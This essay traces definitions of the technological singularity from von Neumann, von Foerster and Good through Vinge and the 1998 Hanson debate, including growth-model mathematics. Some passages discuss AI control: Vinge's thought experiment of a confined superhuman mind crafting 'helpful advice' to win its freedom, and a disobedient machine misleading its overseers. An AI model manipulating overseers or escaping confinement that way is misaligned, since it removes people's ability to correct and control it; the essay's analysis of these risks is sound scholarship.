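# What the technological singularity means: definitions, social content and strategy since the 1950s

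## What a definition of the singularity has to say

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point in history that technology would bring about. Since the 1950s, writers have used the term to mean at least three things: a feedback loop in technology, a limit to what people can predict, and a break in human affairs. In July 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk both declared that the singularity had begun. The analyst Brian Jackson disagreed in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026), because AI had yet to set its own goals or sustain itself. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, called Altman's remark a claim about a word. That seems right, because whether the singularity has begun depends on how it is defined.

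### Two borrowed images

The term "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function has no defined value or grows without limit. A simple example is 1/x, which equals 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, and has no value at x = 0. *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* gives the definition relevant to history, which is the point where an otherwise finite and continuous function becomes infinite. If the function plots some measure of technology against time, the singularity is the date at which that measure becomes infinite.

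The other image comes from physics. A black hole is a region where gravity is so strong that nothing, not even light, can escape. General relativity predicts a singularity at its centre in roughly the mathematician's sense, where density and the curvature of space-time become infinite or, according to *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), meaningless. The event horizon is the boundary, some way out from the centre, from within which no signal can reach the outside. Writers on technology borrowed the horizon as an image for the point beyond which people today cannot foresee events.

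The singularity and the event horizon are different places in a black hole, though people who talk about AI often treat them as the same thing. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) opens by defining the singularity as the moment machines begin to accelerate their own evolution, and ends by saying that the builders of AI are increasingly convinced we have passed its event horizon. The philosopher Nick Bostrom keeps closer to the physics. In remarks in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he describes someone who glides over the horizon and can no longer go back, although everything seems the same as before. If AI's event horizon is like that, nobody could tell from daily life whether we had crossed it.

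In mathematics, by contrast, the approach to a singularity is predictable, because anyone who knows the curve's equation can work out the date of the singularity and every value before it. The comparison with a black hole's horizon is also loose, because the horizon is a fact about space-time, whereas a limit to prediction depends on who is predicting, what they know and how much detail they want.

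### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

The picture that usually goes with the word is a curve shooting upwards, and most people would call that curve exponential. Exponential growth has no singularity. Suppose that a quantity x grows in proportion to its own size, as money does in a savings account:

dx/dt = kx

Here dx/dt is the speed at which x changes and k is a constant. Starting from x₀, the solution is x = x₀·e^(kt), which is finite at every date. No date on the curve stands out, because x takes the same time to double from any starting point. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, argues in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* that from any point on an exponential the way ahead looks impossibly steep and the way behind looks flat, so the sense of being at a critical moment is poor evidence of one.

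This fits awkwardly with the argument of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the term's best-known populariser. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces the name to the point where a function breaks down, usually by going to infinity, and then describes Kurzweil's case as resting on an exponential trend. An exponential function has no such point, so Kurzweil's singularity is not a singularity of that curve.

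Now let the speed depend on the square of x:

dx/dt = kx²

Each doubling of x quadruples its speed. Dividing both sides by x² and adding up the changes from time 0 to time t gives 1/x₀ − 1/x = kt, and therefore

x = x₀ / (1 − k·x₀·t)

The denominator shrinks at a steady rate and reaches zero at t = 1/(k·x₀), when x becomes infinite. The curve is a hyperbola, and that date is a finite-time singularity.

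Let both quantities start at 1 and grow at first by 5% a year:

| Year | Exponential quantity | Hyperbolic quantity | Yearly growth rate of the hyperbolic quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 2 | 10% |
| 15 | 2.1 | 4 | 20% |
| 18 | 2.5 | 10 | 50% |
| 19 | 2.6 | 20 | 100% |
| 20 | 2.7 | infinite | infinite |

The exponential quantity doubles about every fourteen years. The hyperbolic one doubles in ten years, then in five, then in two and a half, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years. The formula gives minus 20 for year 21, which suggests that it no longer applies by then.

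The square is only a convenient choice. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, models the capability A of an AI system with dA/dt = kA^r, where r can be any number. Growth is exponential at r = 1, and any r above 1 gives a singularity at a finite date. That date depends heavily on r. If growth again starts at 5% a year, the singularity falls in year 20 for r = 2, in year 40 for r = 1.5 and in year 200 for r = 1.1. With r = 1.1, the quantity reaches 2.87 times its starting value by year 20, compared with 2.72 times for the exponential. Twenty years of noisy data would hardly be enough to distinguish the curve that has a singularity from the one that doesn't.

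Growth can also be faster than any exponential without having a singularity. Ord's example is dA/dt = A·log(A), whose solution is an exponential of an exponential. Starting from 10, A passes 500 after one unit of time and 24 million after two, but it is still finite at every date. He thinks such an equation is plausible if, for example, A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of that number because they learn a little from one another.

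Ord's more important point is that the feedback loop takes time, because an AI system has to exist before it can help to build the next one. He calls the time each loop takes the generation time. If it cannot fall below some minimum, only finitely many loops fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so a singularity is impossible however large the gains are. A singularity requires the generation time to fall towards zero fast enough. Ord retells a toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which AI researchers run on computers whose speed they keep doubling. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes half a year, and after four years the speed is infinite. If no doubling can take less than a month, there is no mathematical singularity, but change could still be dramatic because computing speed still goes up about 4,000-fold a year.

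Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The usual view is that the model will stop fitting some time before the date of the singularity, much as physicists take a singularity in their equations as a sign that a theory no longer applies there. What happens then is an open question. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) finds that some authors read the date as a sign that the growth cannot last, while others read it as a sign of a coming transition. The paper also warns against being impressed by near misses. One fitted curve for income per head had its singularity in 2005, close to the financial crisis of 2008, and the paper attributes the closeness of the dates to coincidence.

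*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) nevertheless prefers the mathematical definition because it is less ambiguous than other definitions. It is less ambiguous, but it precisely defines an event that almost nobody expects, and it applies equally to computing power, population or the number of patents.

### The basic terms

Most recent definitions replace the abstract x with machine ability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary. Live Science, for example, requires human-level reasoning in any discipline. Superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Neither is the same as the singularity, and Shivam notes that writers usually treat AGI as a milestone that might come before it.

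In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps to build a better system, which does the same in turn. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) contrasts this with the ordinary use of AI in research, which makes the products more efficient but leaves the process that makes them unchanged. Definitions differ on how much of the work the AI must do. Ord counts cases in which humans still do almost everything. Axios reserves the full version for systems that build their successors with minimal human guidance, and says the industry has not reached that point because people still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computers. The claim that recursive self-improvement has started is therefore true in Ord's sense but false in Axios's stricter one. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) includes both weak loops that arguably run already and a fully autonomous loop that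 might grow hyperbolically or fizzle out.

An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in machine ability driven by recursive self-improvement. The statistician I. J. Good coined the term in 1965. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances in AI into months or less. This acceleration is finite. For example, a twelvefold speed-up turns a year's progress into a month's. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes a narrower, software-driven kind, in which recursive self-improvement keeps accelerating progress even if the amount of computing hardware and the number of human researchers stay fixed.

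That paper also distinguishes growth in capability from growth in efficiency. It defines capability as the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency as how much research a given amount of computing yields on those tasks. Growth in efficiency alone eventually stalls because the tasks that AI cannot do limit overall progress. Many models track only efficiency, which is easier to measure, and Ord remarks that these are really models of a labour explosion, meaning more and cheaper workers of the same quality. Anyone who defines the singularity by a feedback loop needs to state which of the two is feeding back.

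### Mechanism, social content and strategic content

Someone could settle all of that and still have told the reader very little about what to expect or what to do. It helps to put three questions to any definition:

- **Mechanism:** what process produces the change?
- **Social content:** what changes for people and institutions, in work, power, law and ways of life?
- **Strategic content:** what should anyone do beforehand?

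This division is the reference's own way of comparing definitions, and plenty of good work answers only one of the questions. Ord mentions dangers and possible restrictions early on, then deliberately sets them aside to study the dynamics. Chan and colleagues address all three questions in separate parts, covering how the loop works, what it might do to society, and what governments should prepare.

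"AI systems double the pace of AI research every year" is a decent start at describing a mechanism, since it includes what acts, on what, and how fast. The pace would be 32 times today's after five years and 1,024 times after ten. This is exponential growth, so there is no mathematical singularity in it. It is still unclear whether the doubling depends on buying twice the hardware each year, and whether "pace" means more papers or better systems.

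The social content is missing altogether:

- Who owns the systems? The sentence fits a world in which one company keeps them for its own use and a world in which anyone can run them. Chan and colleagues think that wide diffusion could help to preserve checks on power, and that privileged or secret access could threaten existing institutions.
- Who decides whether to build the next system? It might be a company's management, a government, or in practice the AI systems already doing the research.
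- What becomes of work? A faster pace of AI research bears directly on AI researchers. For nurses or clerks it depends on employers who have to reorganise how work gets done, and Axios points out that even a rapid explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to change daily life.
- What becomes of law? Courts and legislatures do not double their pace every year, and neither do many of the protections that laws call for. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines: AI might speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time.

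The sentence doesn't imply a plan either. A reader who expects the doubling to bring earlier medical cures will want it to continue, while a reader who expects people to lose control of the systems will want something like the monthly speed limits on capability that Ord lists among possible restrictions. These readers can agree completely about the mechanism and still want different things, because each has had to supply the social content themselves.

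The mechanism still affects the plan somewhat. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a company can use an improved system for further research almost at once, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. A software loop could run a long way inside one company before outsiders noticed, so Chan and colleagues first ask governments to find out how much AI research the companies have already automated. If the loop ran mainly through new chip factories, outsiders would probably have more warning, and that request would be less urgent.

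## Von Neumann, von Foerster and Good, 1955 to 1965

Histories of the idea usually begin with Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of John von Neumann, who died in February 1957. Von Neumann was a Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to found game theory and modern computing. Ulam, a fellow mathematician and friend, wrote the obituary for the American Mathematical Society, and used the word "singularity" in one sentence of it.

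### One conversation

In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. He writes that these developments seem to be leading towards "some essential singularity" in human history. After that point, in his words, "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

Ulam doesn't return to the subject. Just before this sentence, he quotes von Neumann directly on whether people will go on caring about science, but he puts no quotation marks around the remark about the singularity. That remark is Ulam's summary, and it isn't clear which of them came up with the word. Ulam (1957) sent a first draft to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and explained in a separate letter that he had written it in haste to meet a deadline, though he expected to have time for changes. Later writers are less careful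 about the attribution. Danaylov (2012), in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, presents Ulam's wording as von Neumann's own.

Both men would have known "essential singularity" as a technical term. The function 1/x has a milder kind of singularity at 0, where its size grows without limit. A function has no such settled behaviour near an essential singularity. For example, e^(1/x) grows without limit as x approaches 0 from the positive side, but shrinks towards 0 as x approaches from the negative side. If x can be a complex number, the function comes as close as you like to any value, however near x stays to 0. In this technical sense, the phrase would suit a turning point where even the direction of change is unclear. But "essential" might just be an ordinary adjective here, and Ulam doesn't explain it.

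Either way, Ulam describes a break in human affairs and gives no mechanism for it beyond accelerating progress. He doesn't mention a thinking machine or a date in the sentence. Its only social content is that life as we know it would end, with nothing about what would replace it.

### Can We Survive Technology?

Von Neumann's own essay on the subject, *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), is more specific and quite different in outlook. He wrote it for a Fortune series which, according to The Free Press, asked prominent Americans to imagine the country in 1980. He describes a crisis, which he blames on the world having become too small and too badly organised for its technology, and never mentions a singularity.

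Von Neumann's argument starts with the industrial revolution, which made energy cheaper, machines easier to control and communication faster. Each of these strengthened the other two. He thought people had mostly used the extra speed to do larger things in the same time, rather than the same things in less time, because human reaction times and habits set the pace of most activities. Companies, armies and states therefore spread over larger areas. This expansion acted as a safety factor, since new territory and larger political units could absorb the tensions that technology produced. But it couldn't continue beyond the size of the Earth, and he believed the world had reached that limit or was close to it.

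His clearest example was war. He argued that by 1940 even the larger countries of continental western Europe were too small to survive a major defeat, and only Russia could take one without collapsing. After 1945, better aircraft and communications might have made Russia too small as well, even without nuclear weapons. He expected existing nations soon to be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900.

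His other main example was deliberate control of the climate. He thought that people could melt ice fields by spreading thin layers of coloured matter over them, at a cost comparable to building the railways. Measures in the Arctic might then change the weather in temperate countries, which would tie nations together more closely than the threat of war had. Fabius Maximus' *One of humanity’s greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (2018), an annotated reprint of the essay, points out that this level of control is still far off. So is free energy, which he suggested might arrive within a few decades. These errors don't weaken his general argument much, because it only requires that some technologies have effects that no border can contain, as nuclear weapons do.

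The obvious response to dangerous technology is to ban it, and von Neumann gave several reasons why this would fail:

- The parts of technology and science depend on one another so heavily that, in the long run, stopping one part would mean stopping all progress.
- Useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate. Military secrecy tries to do something similar, and he thought it worked for perhaps five years. A ban would have to last.
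- Whoever broke a ban would gain an advantage over everyone else, so somebody would have to enforce it worldwide. An authority capable of this could exist only if the world had already solved its international problems.
- Prohibiting invention goes against the whole outlook of the industrial age. He considered this the most important reason, and thought that only people who had already lived through the disasters in question would accept such a ban.

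The point about enforcement seems the hardest to answer. The first point is weaker, because a government can restrict one application without abolishing the science behind it. A short reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Can we survive technology by John von Neumann*, disputes von Neumann's apparent conclusion that differential technological development (speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones) is doomed. His own example of nuclear weapons also provides some evidence against him because, as Fabius Maximus notes, they have spread less than people in the 1950s expected. This might owe as much to cost and luck as to restraint, but it suggests there are options between a perfect ban and no ban.

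Von Neumann would have preferred to abolish war, but he doubted that the revulsion against it would last, since the revulsion after the First World War hadn't survived twenty years. The alternative he saw was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". He also thought that new political forms and procedures would be necessary, though he didn't describe any. In closing lines that the Institute for Advanced Study reprints in *Of Historical Note*, he called it unreasonable to ask in advance for a complete recipe and wrote, "We can specify only the human qualities required: patience, flexibility, intelligence."

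This offers little strategy. It describes the qualities decision-makers should have, which are close to what later writers would call wisdom, without specifying who those people are or what they should decide. It also fits poorly with Ulam's sentence, in which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Von Neumann's most hopeful answer in the essay is that humanity has faced similar tests before and seems able to come through, "after varying amounts of trouble". The two passages could be compatible if people survive but live very differently. Still, anyone who cites von Neumann as the first to predict the singularity is relying on Ulam's summary of a conversation rather than on von Neumann's own essay, which predicts something less final.

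The essay assumes that human reaction times set the pace of events, so technology mainly changes their scale. This assumption matters for what came later, because machines that made the decisions themselves could change the pace too. Von Neumann expected computers to take on much more industrial control and economic planning, but he didn't discuss machines that design machines.

### The doomsday equation

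*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) included a mechanism and a date, both of which Ulam's sentence lacked. Its three authors worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois, and their model described the growth of the world's population.

In most animal populations, growth slows as numbers rise, because more individuals compete for the same food. Fruit flies in a milk bottle behave like this. The authors thought that humans might be different because they can communicate and cooperate. If a larger population cooperates better against natural hazards, then living conditions improve as numbers rise, and growth speeds up. They therefore supposed that the growth rate per person rises with the population N, in proportion to N^(1/k), where k is a constant to be found from the data. This gives

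dN/dt = a₀·N^(1 + 1/k)

and the solution is

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

Here a₀ and K are constants and t₀ is the date when N becomes infinite. If k is 1, this is exactly the hyperbolic growth described in the previous section.

To test the idea, the authors collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and chose the constants that fitted them best. They found k = 0.990 ± 0.009, K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹ and t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years:

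N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The curve typically differed from the estimates by about 7%, a close fit for two thousand years of history. The date t₀ works out as Friday, 13 November 2026.

The authors were partly joking. They calculated that Charlemagne, with the population figures of his time, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also ran the curve backwards, which put the first human being about 200 billion years ago, several times astronomers' estimate of the age of the universe at the time. But they seriously wanted to stir up the debate about population control. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* introduced von Foerster to its readers as the latest person to warn of extinction.

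This is how the equation compares with the real population:

| Date | Equation (billions) | Actual population (billions, approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Start of 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Start of 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| Start of 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |
| November 2025 | 179 | 8.2 |

For more than three decades the equation, if anything, underestimated the population. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway to the date, the population was still ahead of the curve. One year before the date, the equation gives about 22 times the real population. In early October 2026, five weeks before the predicted doomsday, about 8.3 billion people are alive. Even if the date is moved to the late end of its margin of error, in the middle of 2032, and the other constants are unchanged, the equation gives a current population of more than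 30 billion.

Population growth departed from the equation long before the totals showed it. According to the equation, the yearly growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, so it should have risen from 1.5% in 1960 to 3.7% in 2000. The real rate peaked at about 2% in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%. People in most countries had fewer children as incomes and education rose, child deaths fell and contraception spread. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes this as the breaking of a loop in which more people produced more technology, which in turn led to more people. The loop broke when more technology stopped leading to more people. He adds that AI might repair it by turning money into researchers, without needing more people.

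The curve had to fail at some point even if families had stayed large, because, as Ord objects, human generations have a minimum length. One year before doomsday, the curve requires the population to grow at 99% a year, although a pregnancy alone takes nine months.

Von Foerster and his colleagues thought that humanity would need a control mechanism, which they called a "peoplo-stat", to bring the average family down to a little over two children. The world average is now roughly at that level. Governments have tried to influence family size, sometimes brutally, but nobody built a worldwide peoplo-stat.

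The mechanism was precise, with a date and a margin of error, but it gave no information about how people would live. Von Foerster and his co-authors argued that technology would keep up with the demand for food, so our descendants would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". This doesn't follow from the equation in any useful way. One year before doomsday, the equation gives about 3,400 people per square mile of land, which is about as crowded as Bangladesh is today. It reaches one person per square metre only about eleven hours before the end. It also leaves out how parents decide how many children to have, which is what took the real population off the curve.

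### Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, applied the idea of a feedback loop to machines. He wasn't the first to expect machines to overtake people. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip our "feeble powers" and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. Good's contribution was to single out machine design as the activity that would drive the process. His best-known version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965):

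1. An ultraintelligent machine is a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. Therefore the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

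Gizmodo calls this a simple and elegant proof. It is elegant, but it isn't a proof.

The third claim does not quite follow. Good reasons that people built the machine and the machine is better than people at building machines, so it should be able to build something better than itself. But he compares the machine with any one person, and no one person designs a modern computer. A machine could be better than every individual engineer and still design computers more slowly than an industry with thousands of engineers, at least until there were many copies of it.

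The larger gap is between "could design even better machines" and "explosion", because "better" can mean better by very little. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability, its successor scores 110, and each later gain is half the size of the one before. Every machine designs a better one, but none reaches 120. An explosion requires gains that stay large enough, and rounds of design that are short enough, for ability to grow quickly. Good estimates neither in his statement of the argument, and he doesn't address whether the machine would have the materials, factories and experiments needed to turn a design into a working successor.

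Good's inference is plausible. If the first machine is far beyond any human designer, the early gains could well be large, and people could copy a successful machine, which they can't do with a successful engineer. The explosion needn't be endless either, since a few big improvements might be enough for everything Good wanted to conclude. But "unquestionably" is much too strong, because whether the gains shrink is an empirical question about how hard machines are to design, and defining ultraintelligence doesn't settle it.

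Much of Good's conclusion doesn't depend on the explosion. A machine that far surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity has, by definition, left human intelligence behind. It is also a better inventor than any of us, which is most of what "the last invention" requires. The explosion would make machines improve faster and get further ahead. Somebody who rejects the fourth claim could still accept that the first ultraintelligent machine would be a turning point, and would still have to worry about controlling it.

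The condition about docility is therefore important, but it is easily left out. Danaylov quotes the argument but stops at "need ever make", just before the condition, and so does a page of quotations about Good at Roanoke College. This makes the sentence an unconditional promise, when Good's claim holds only if the machine is willing to explain how to control it. The condition is somewhat circular, because people would need some reason to trust the machine before they could rely on its advice about how to keep it trustworthy. A disobedient machine could give bad advice, and people much less intelligent than it might not notice.

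Good had taken a different approach to control in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), which described an "explosion" that would follow once a machine was good enough to design a better one. People would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines and no longer need to work. The result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. This approach requires the builders to get the machine's aims right beforehand, whereas in the 1965 version they depend on what the machine tells them afterwards.

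Good also considered ordinary social effects. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), he suggested that intelligent machines could offer useful political and economic advice, and would need to do so to make up for the problems their existence caused. He had in mind overpopulation, because the machines would eliminate disease, and unemployment, because they would design efficient robots. This is more social content than von Foerster or Ulam provided. But Good relied on the machines to solve the problems they caused, and didn't ask who would own the machines or whether anyone would be free to reject their advice.

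Good opened his 1965 paper with a strategy: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He later changed his mind. According to James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good wrote an autobiographical note in the third person in 1998. In it he recalled that sentence as a product of the Cold War and suspected that "survival" should now read "extinction". He had come to think that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. Von Neumann had given much the same reason in 1955 for thinking that a ban on dangerous technology would not hold.

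## Vinge's limit to prediction and Kurzweil's curve, 1983 to 2005

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, centred the idea of the singularity on superhuman intelligence. In an interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he recalled first using the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. In a piece of about 900 words in the January 1983 issue of Omni magazine, he wrote that once we create intelligences greater than our own, history will reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He thought this already prevented writers from imagining a realistic interstellar future, and that a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough for readers to understand the world.

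### Superhuman intelligence and the opaque wall

The full argument came ten years later, at a symposium that NASA sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes:

- computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people
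- large computer networks that wake up together with their users
- links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman
- biological improvements to the human brain

Every route except the biological one depends largely on better hardware. Hardware had improved steadily for decades, and Vinge based his dates mainly on that trend.

Vinge took his mechanism from Good's intelligence explosion and added a reason to expect it to be fast. Natural selection has to test every solution in the real world, while people can test solutions in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would bring another change of that size. He also thought Good had missed the most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would not be our tool, any more than we are the tools of rabbits.

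Vinge quoted Ulam's sentence about von Neumann, but took von Neumann to be thinking of ordinary progress. For Vinge, the essence of the singularity was the creation of superhuman minds, which would make the future unpredictable. Any model of the future assumes something about who makes the inventions and decisions. If minds that we can't understand make them, we have to discard the model. He reported that science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future" that kept getting closer.

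How much we can predict beyond the singularity depends on what the new minds are like. Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-like mind running very fast, from strong superhumanity, a different kind of mind. A dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years would probably not arrive at any human insight, and he suspected that we stand in a similar position to strong superhumanity. In a 1995 Wired interview, included in Elon University's collection of early predictions, he said that things were "completely unknowable" beyond the singularity. His essay nevertheless discusses extinction, immortality and minds that could copy and merge parts of themselves.

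The essay also listed signs that people should see before the singularity. Automation would take over higher and higher levels of work, until only a small elite did anything truly productive and lasting technological unemployment finally arrived. Radical ideas would become commonplace faster. Vinge thought the delay had already fallen from decades to about eighteen months, although he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age. If the singularity was not going to happen, hardware progress would level off because engineers couldn't automate the design of such complicated machines. People would enjoy a golden age, but progress would end.

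He added a more technical sign in 1998. He expected that if programmers kept specifying software step by step, large systems would keep failing and the singularity would not come. If they started to use less predictable, biological methods on powerful hardware, he thought it probably would. This sign has held up well, because engineers now produce the leading AI systems by training neural networks on data instead of writing out rules. That supports his view of how powerful software would develop, but it isn't evidence that nobody can foresee the results.

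### Bans, cages and intelligence amplification

Vinge's views on strategy start from the claim that if the singularity is possible, it will happen even if every government fears it. He argued that each advance in automation offers such a large economic or military advantage that banning it merely ensures that somebody else gets it first. Von Neumann's argument about enforcement was similar, but Vinge stated it more flatly and didn't consider whether governments might delay a technology they couldn't prevent forever.

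The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested building superhuman machines but confining them, physically or with rules, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. In response, Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner is about half a minute for the masters, so the prisoner has years to prepare each piece of "helpful advice" and could choose advice that eventually leads to freedom. Vinge chose the million as an illustration, and the argument works with a much smaller number. It assumes that the masters act on advice they can't fully check. People who never acted on such advice would be safer, but would get little benefit from the machine.

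Vinge thought that rules built into the machine's mind would fail for a different reason. Rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, and competition would favour people who built machines without them. The argument is weaker if competitors can agree on limits or if safe machines turn out to be nearly as useful.

Vinge thought people might still influence the starting conditions. He compared humanity to someone about to set off an avalanche, who may have some influence over its path but can't easily tell which nudge is the right one. He suggested intelligence amplification (IA), or raising human intelligence with technology. This seemed easier than AI because humans already embody solutions to the hardest problems, and engineers could build on those solutions without first understanding them. It would also allow people to take part in whatever came next. He proposed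 chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, decision aids that users could guide as well as consult, and direct links to the brain. He noted that a link carrying even 100 bits per second would help stroke patients who otherwise had to choose from menus.

Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification (IA) would be clearly safer, but he concluded that it might not be. One of his reviewers warned that amplifying individuals would create a sinister elite. Vinge added that humans evolved through millions of years of deadly competition, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an amplified person. He also remarked, in brackets, that software for running group work would, if used in politics, simply enforce the power of whoever made the rules. This is one of the few places where he considers who would be in charge, and he doesn't pursue it. He still recommends research into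 IA because it may give us more options.

### The exchange of 1998

The economist Robin Hanson thought conversations about the singularity ranged too widely for anyone to examine the idea properly. As he explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and an open discussion followed on an email list for two weeks in September 1998.

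Several of the commentators rejected Vinge's limit to prediction. Bostrom pointed out that Vinge seemed to believe three separate claims: that progress would become extremely fast, that superintelligence would arrive, and that nobody could know what came afterwards. It was unclear whether all three were part of the definition. Bostrom doubted the third claim and thought it did harm, because anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well. He predicted that a superintelligence would probably spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and would shape what it reached according to the values its makers had given it, unless they made a serious mistake. Those values might be hard to forecast, but people can at least study them.

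Michael Nielsen, a physicist who worked on quantum computing, asked what "unknowable" could mean. Before the 1996 American election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but it was reasonable to think it very likely. Useful prediction only requires grounds for thinking some futures more likely than others, and Nielsen considered it ridiculous to claim that we had none. For example, a superintelligence probably couldn't send signals faster than light, and computer scientists have proved that some problems can't be solved efficiently by any ordinary or quantum computer. He conceded that he was less sure anyone could say much about how political and economic institutions would develop, which is most of what people want to know about.

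Hanson's own objections were partly economic. If an engineer trying to become smarter always needs the same amount of work for each 1% gain, each gain comes sooner than the last, because a smarter engineer works faster. This gives the equation dx/dt = kx² from the first section, and intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date. But people usually make the easiest improvements first. If the work needed for each further 1% rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel out and growth is only exponential. Hanson observed that computers had made engineers much more capable for decades without speeding up the progress of computer chips, because the design tasks had become harder too. He also argued that faster thinking would cause a one-off jump in output, with no reason for output to grow faster afterwards.

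Hanson also disputed Vinge's claim that we would understand superhuman minds only as well as goldfish understand us. He replied that goldfish fail to understand us because they can't think abstractly at all, whereas people can, and groups of people already manage systems that no individual understands. Hal Finney, another participant, thought the comparison proved less than it seemed to, even if we accept it. Insects know nothing of human society, but a butterfly can predict that a large animal may be dangerous.

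The philosopher Max More accepted that human-level AI would come but doubted that later changes would happen as quickly as predicted. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", because a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and organisations. Businesses, for comparison, had used computers for decades before the gains in productivity became visible.

Writers also disagreed about whether to expect a single event. Alexander Chislenko, who studied networks of software agents, thought that each generation becomes excited about whichever quantity is about to peak, and that interest had moved in this way from population to energy, then to space travel and computing. He preferred the term "Concept Horizon", for a horizon that may lie in different places for different people. He suggested that the world had already become unpredictable for most people.

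Vinge denied that anything would become infinite and reduced his position to two claims: superhuman intelligence is plausible within a fairly short time, and progress after it would be qualitatively less understandable than past progress. He told Hanson that he had no decisive argument against him and had come to find a more level-headed picture of superhumanity more plausible, in which a superhuman might be a fairly ordinary conscious mind with extraordinary intuition. But he still instinctively favoured the stronger claim. He told Chislenko that computing deserves special attention because of its plausible connection with superhuman minds. To those who preferred to call the singularity a horizon, he replied that the word suggests the same person travelling onwards, whereas he expected change large enough to upset the idea of a lasting self.

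Vinge conceded less on speed. He thought a slow transition would be much safer and hoped for one, but he would have bet on a very fast one. He most feared a fast transition during an arms race between two states that each believed the first to reach superintelligence would win for good. Hanson considered speed the real dispute. In a post called *Singularity*, he complained that Vinge thought changes most people would accept as possible over a billion years were likely within a few years, and had only analogies to support this.

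In Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Hanson gave up and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge just meant "big changes will come when we get superhumans". That is a little unfair, since Vinge also maintained that the changes would be harder to understand. But that is a matter of degree, and the image of a wall suggests an absolute limit. The milder definition is easier to defend, and it leaves open which things people can still foresee.

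### From forecast to cause

In 1991, Mark Potts coined the word "singularitarian" for anyone who believed in the concept of a singularity, whether or not they acted on that belief. Potts, who used the name Mark Plus, belonged to the Extropians, a movement that hoped technology would remove most limits on human life.

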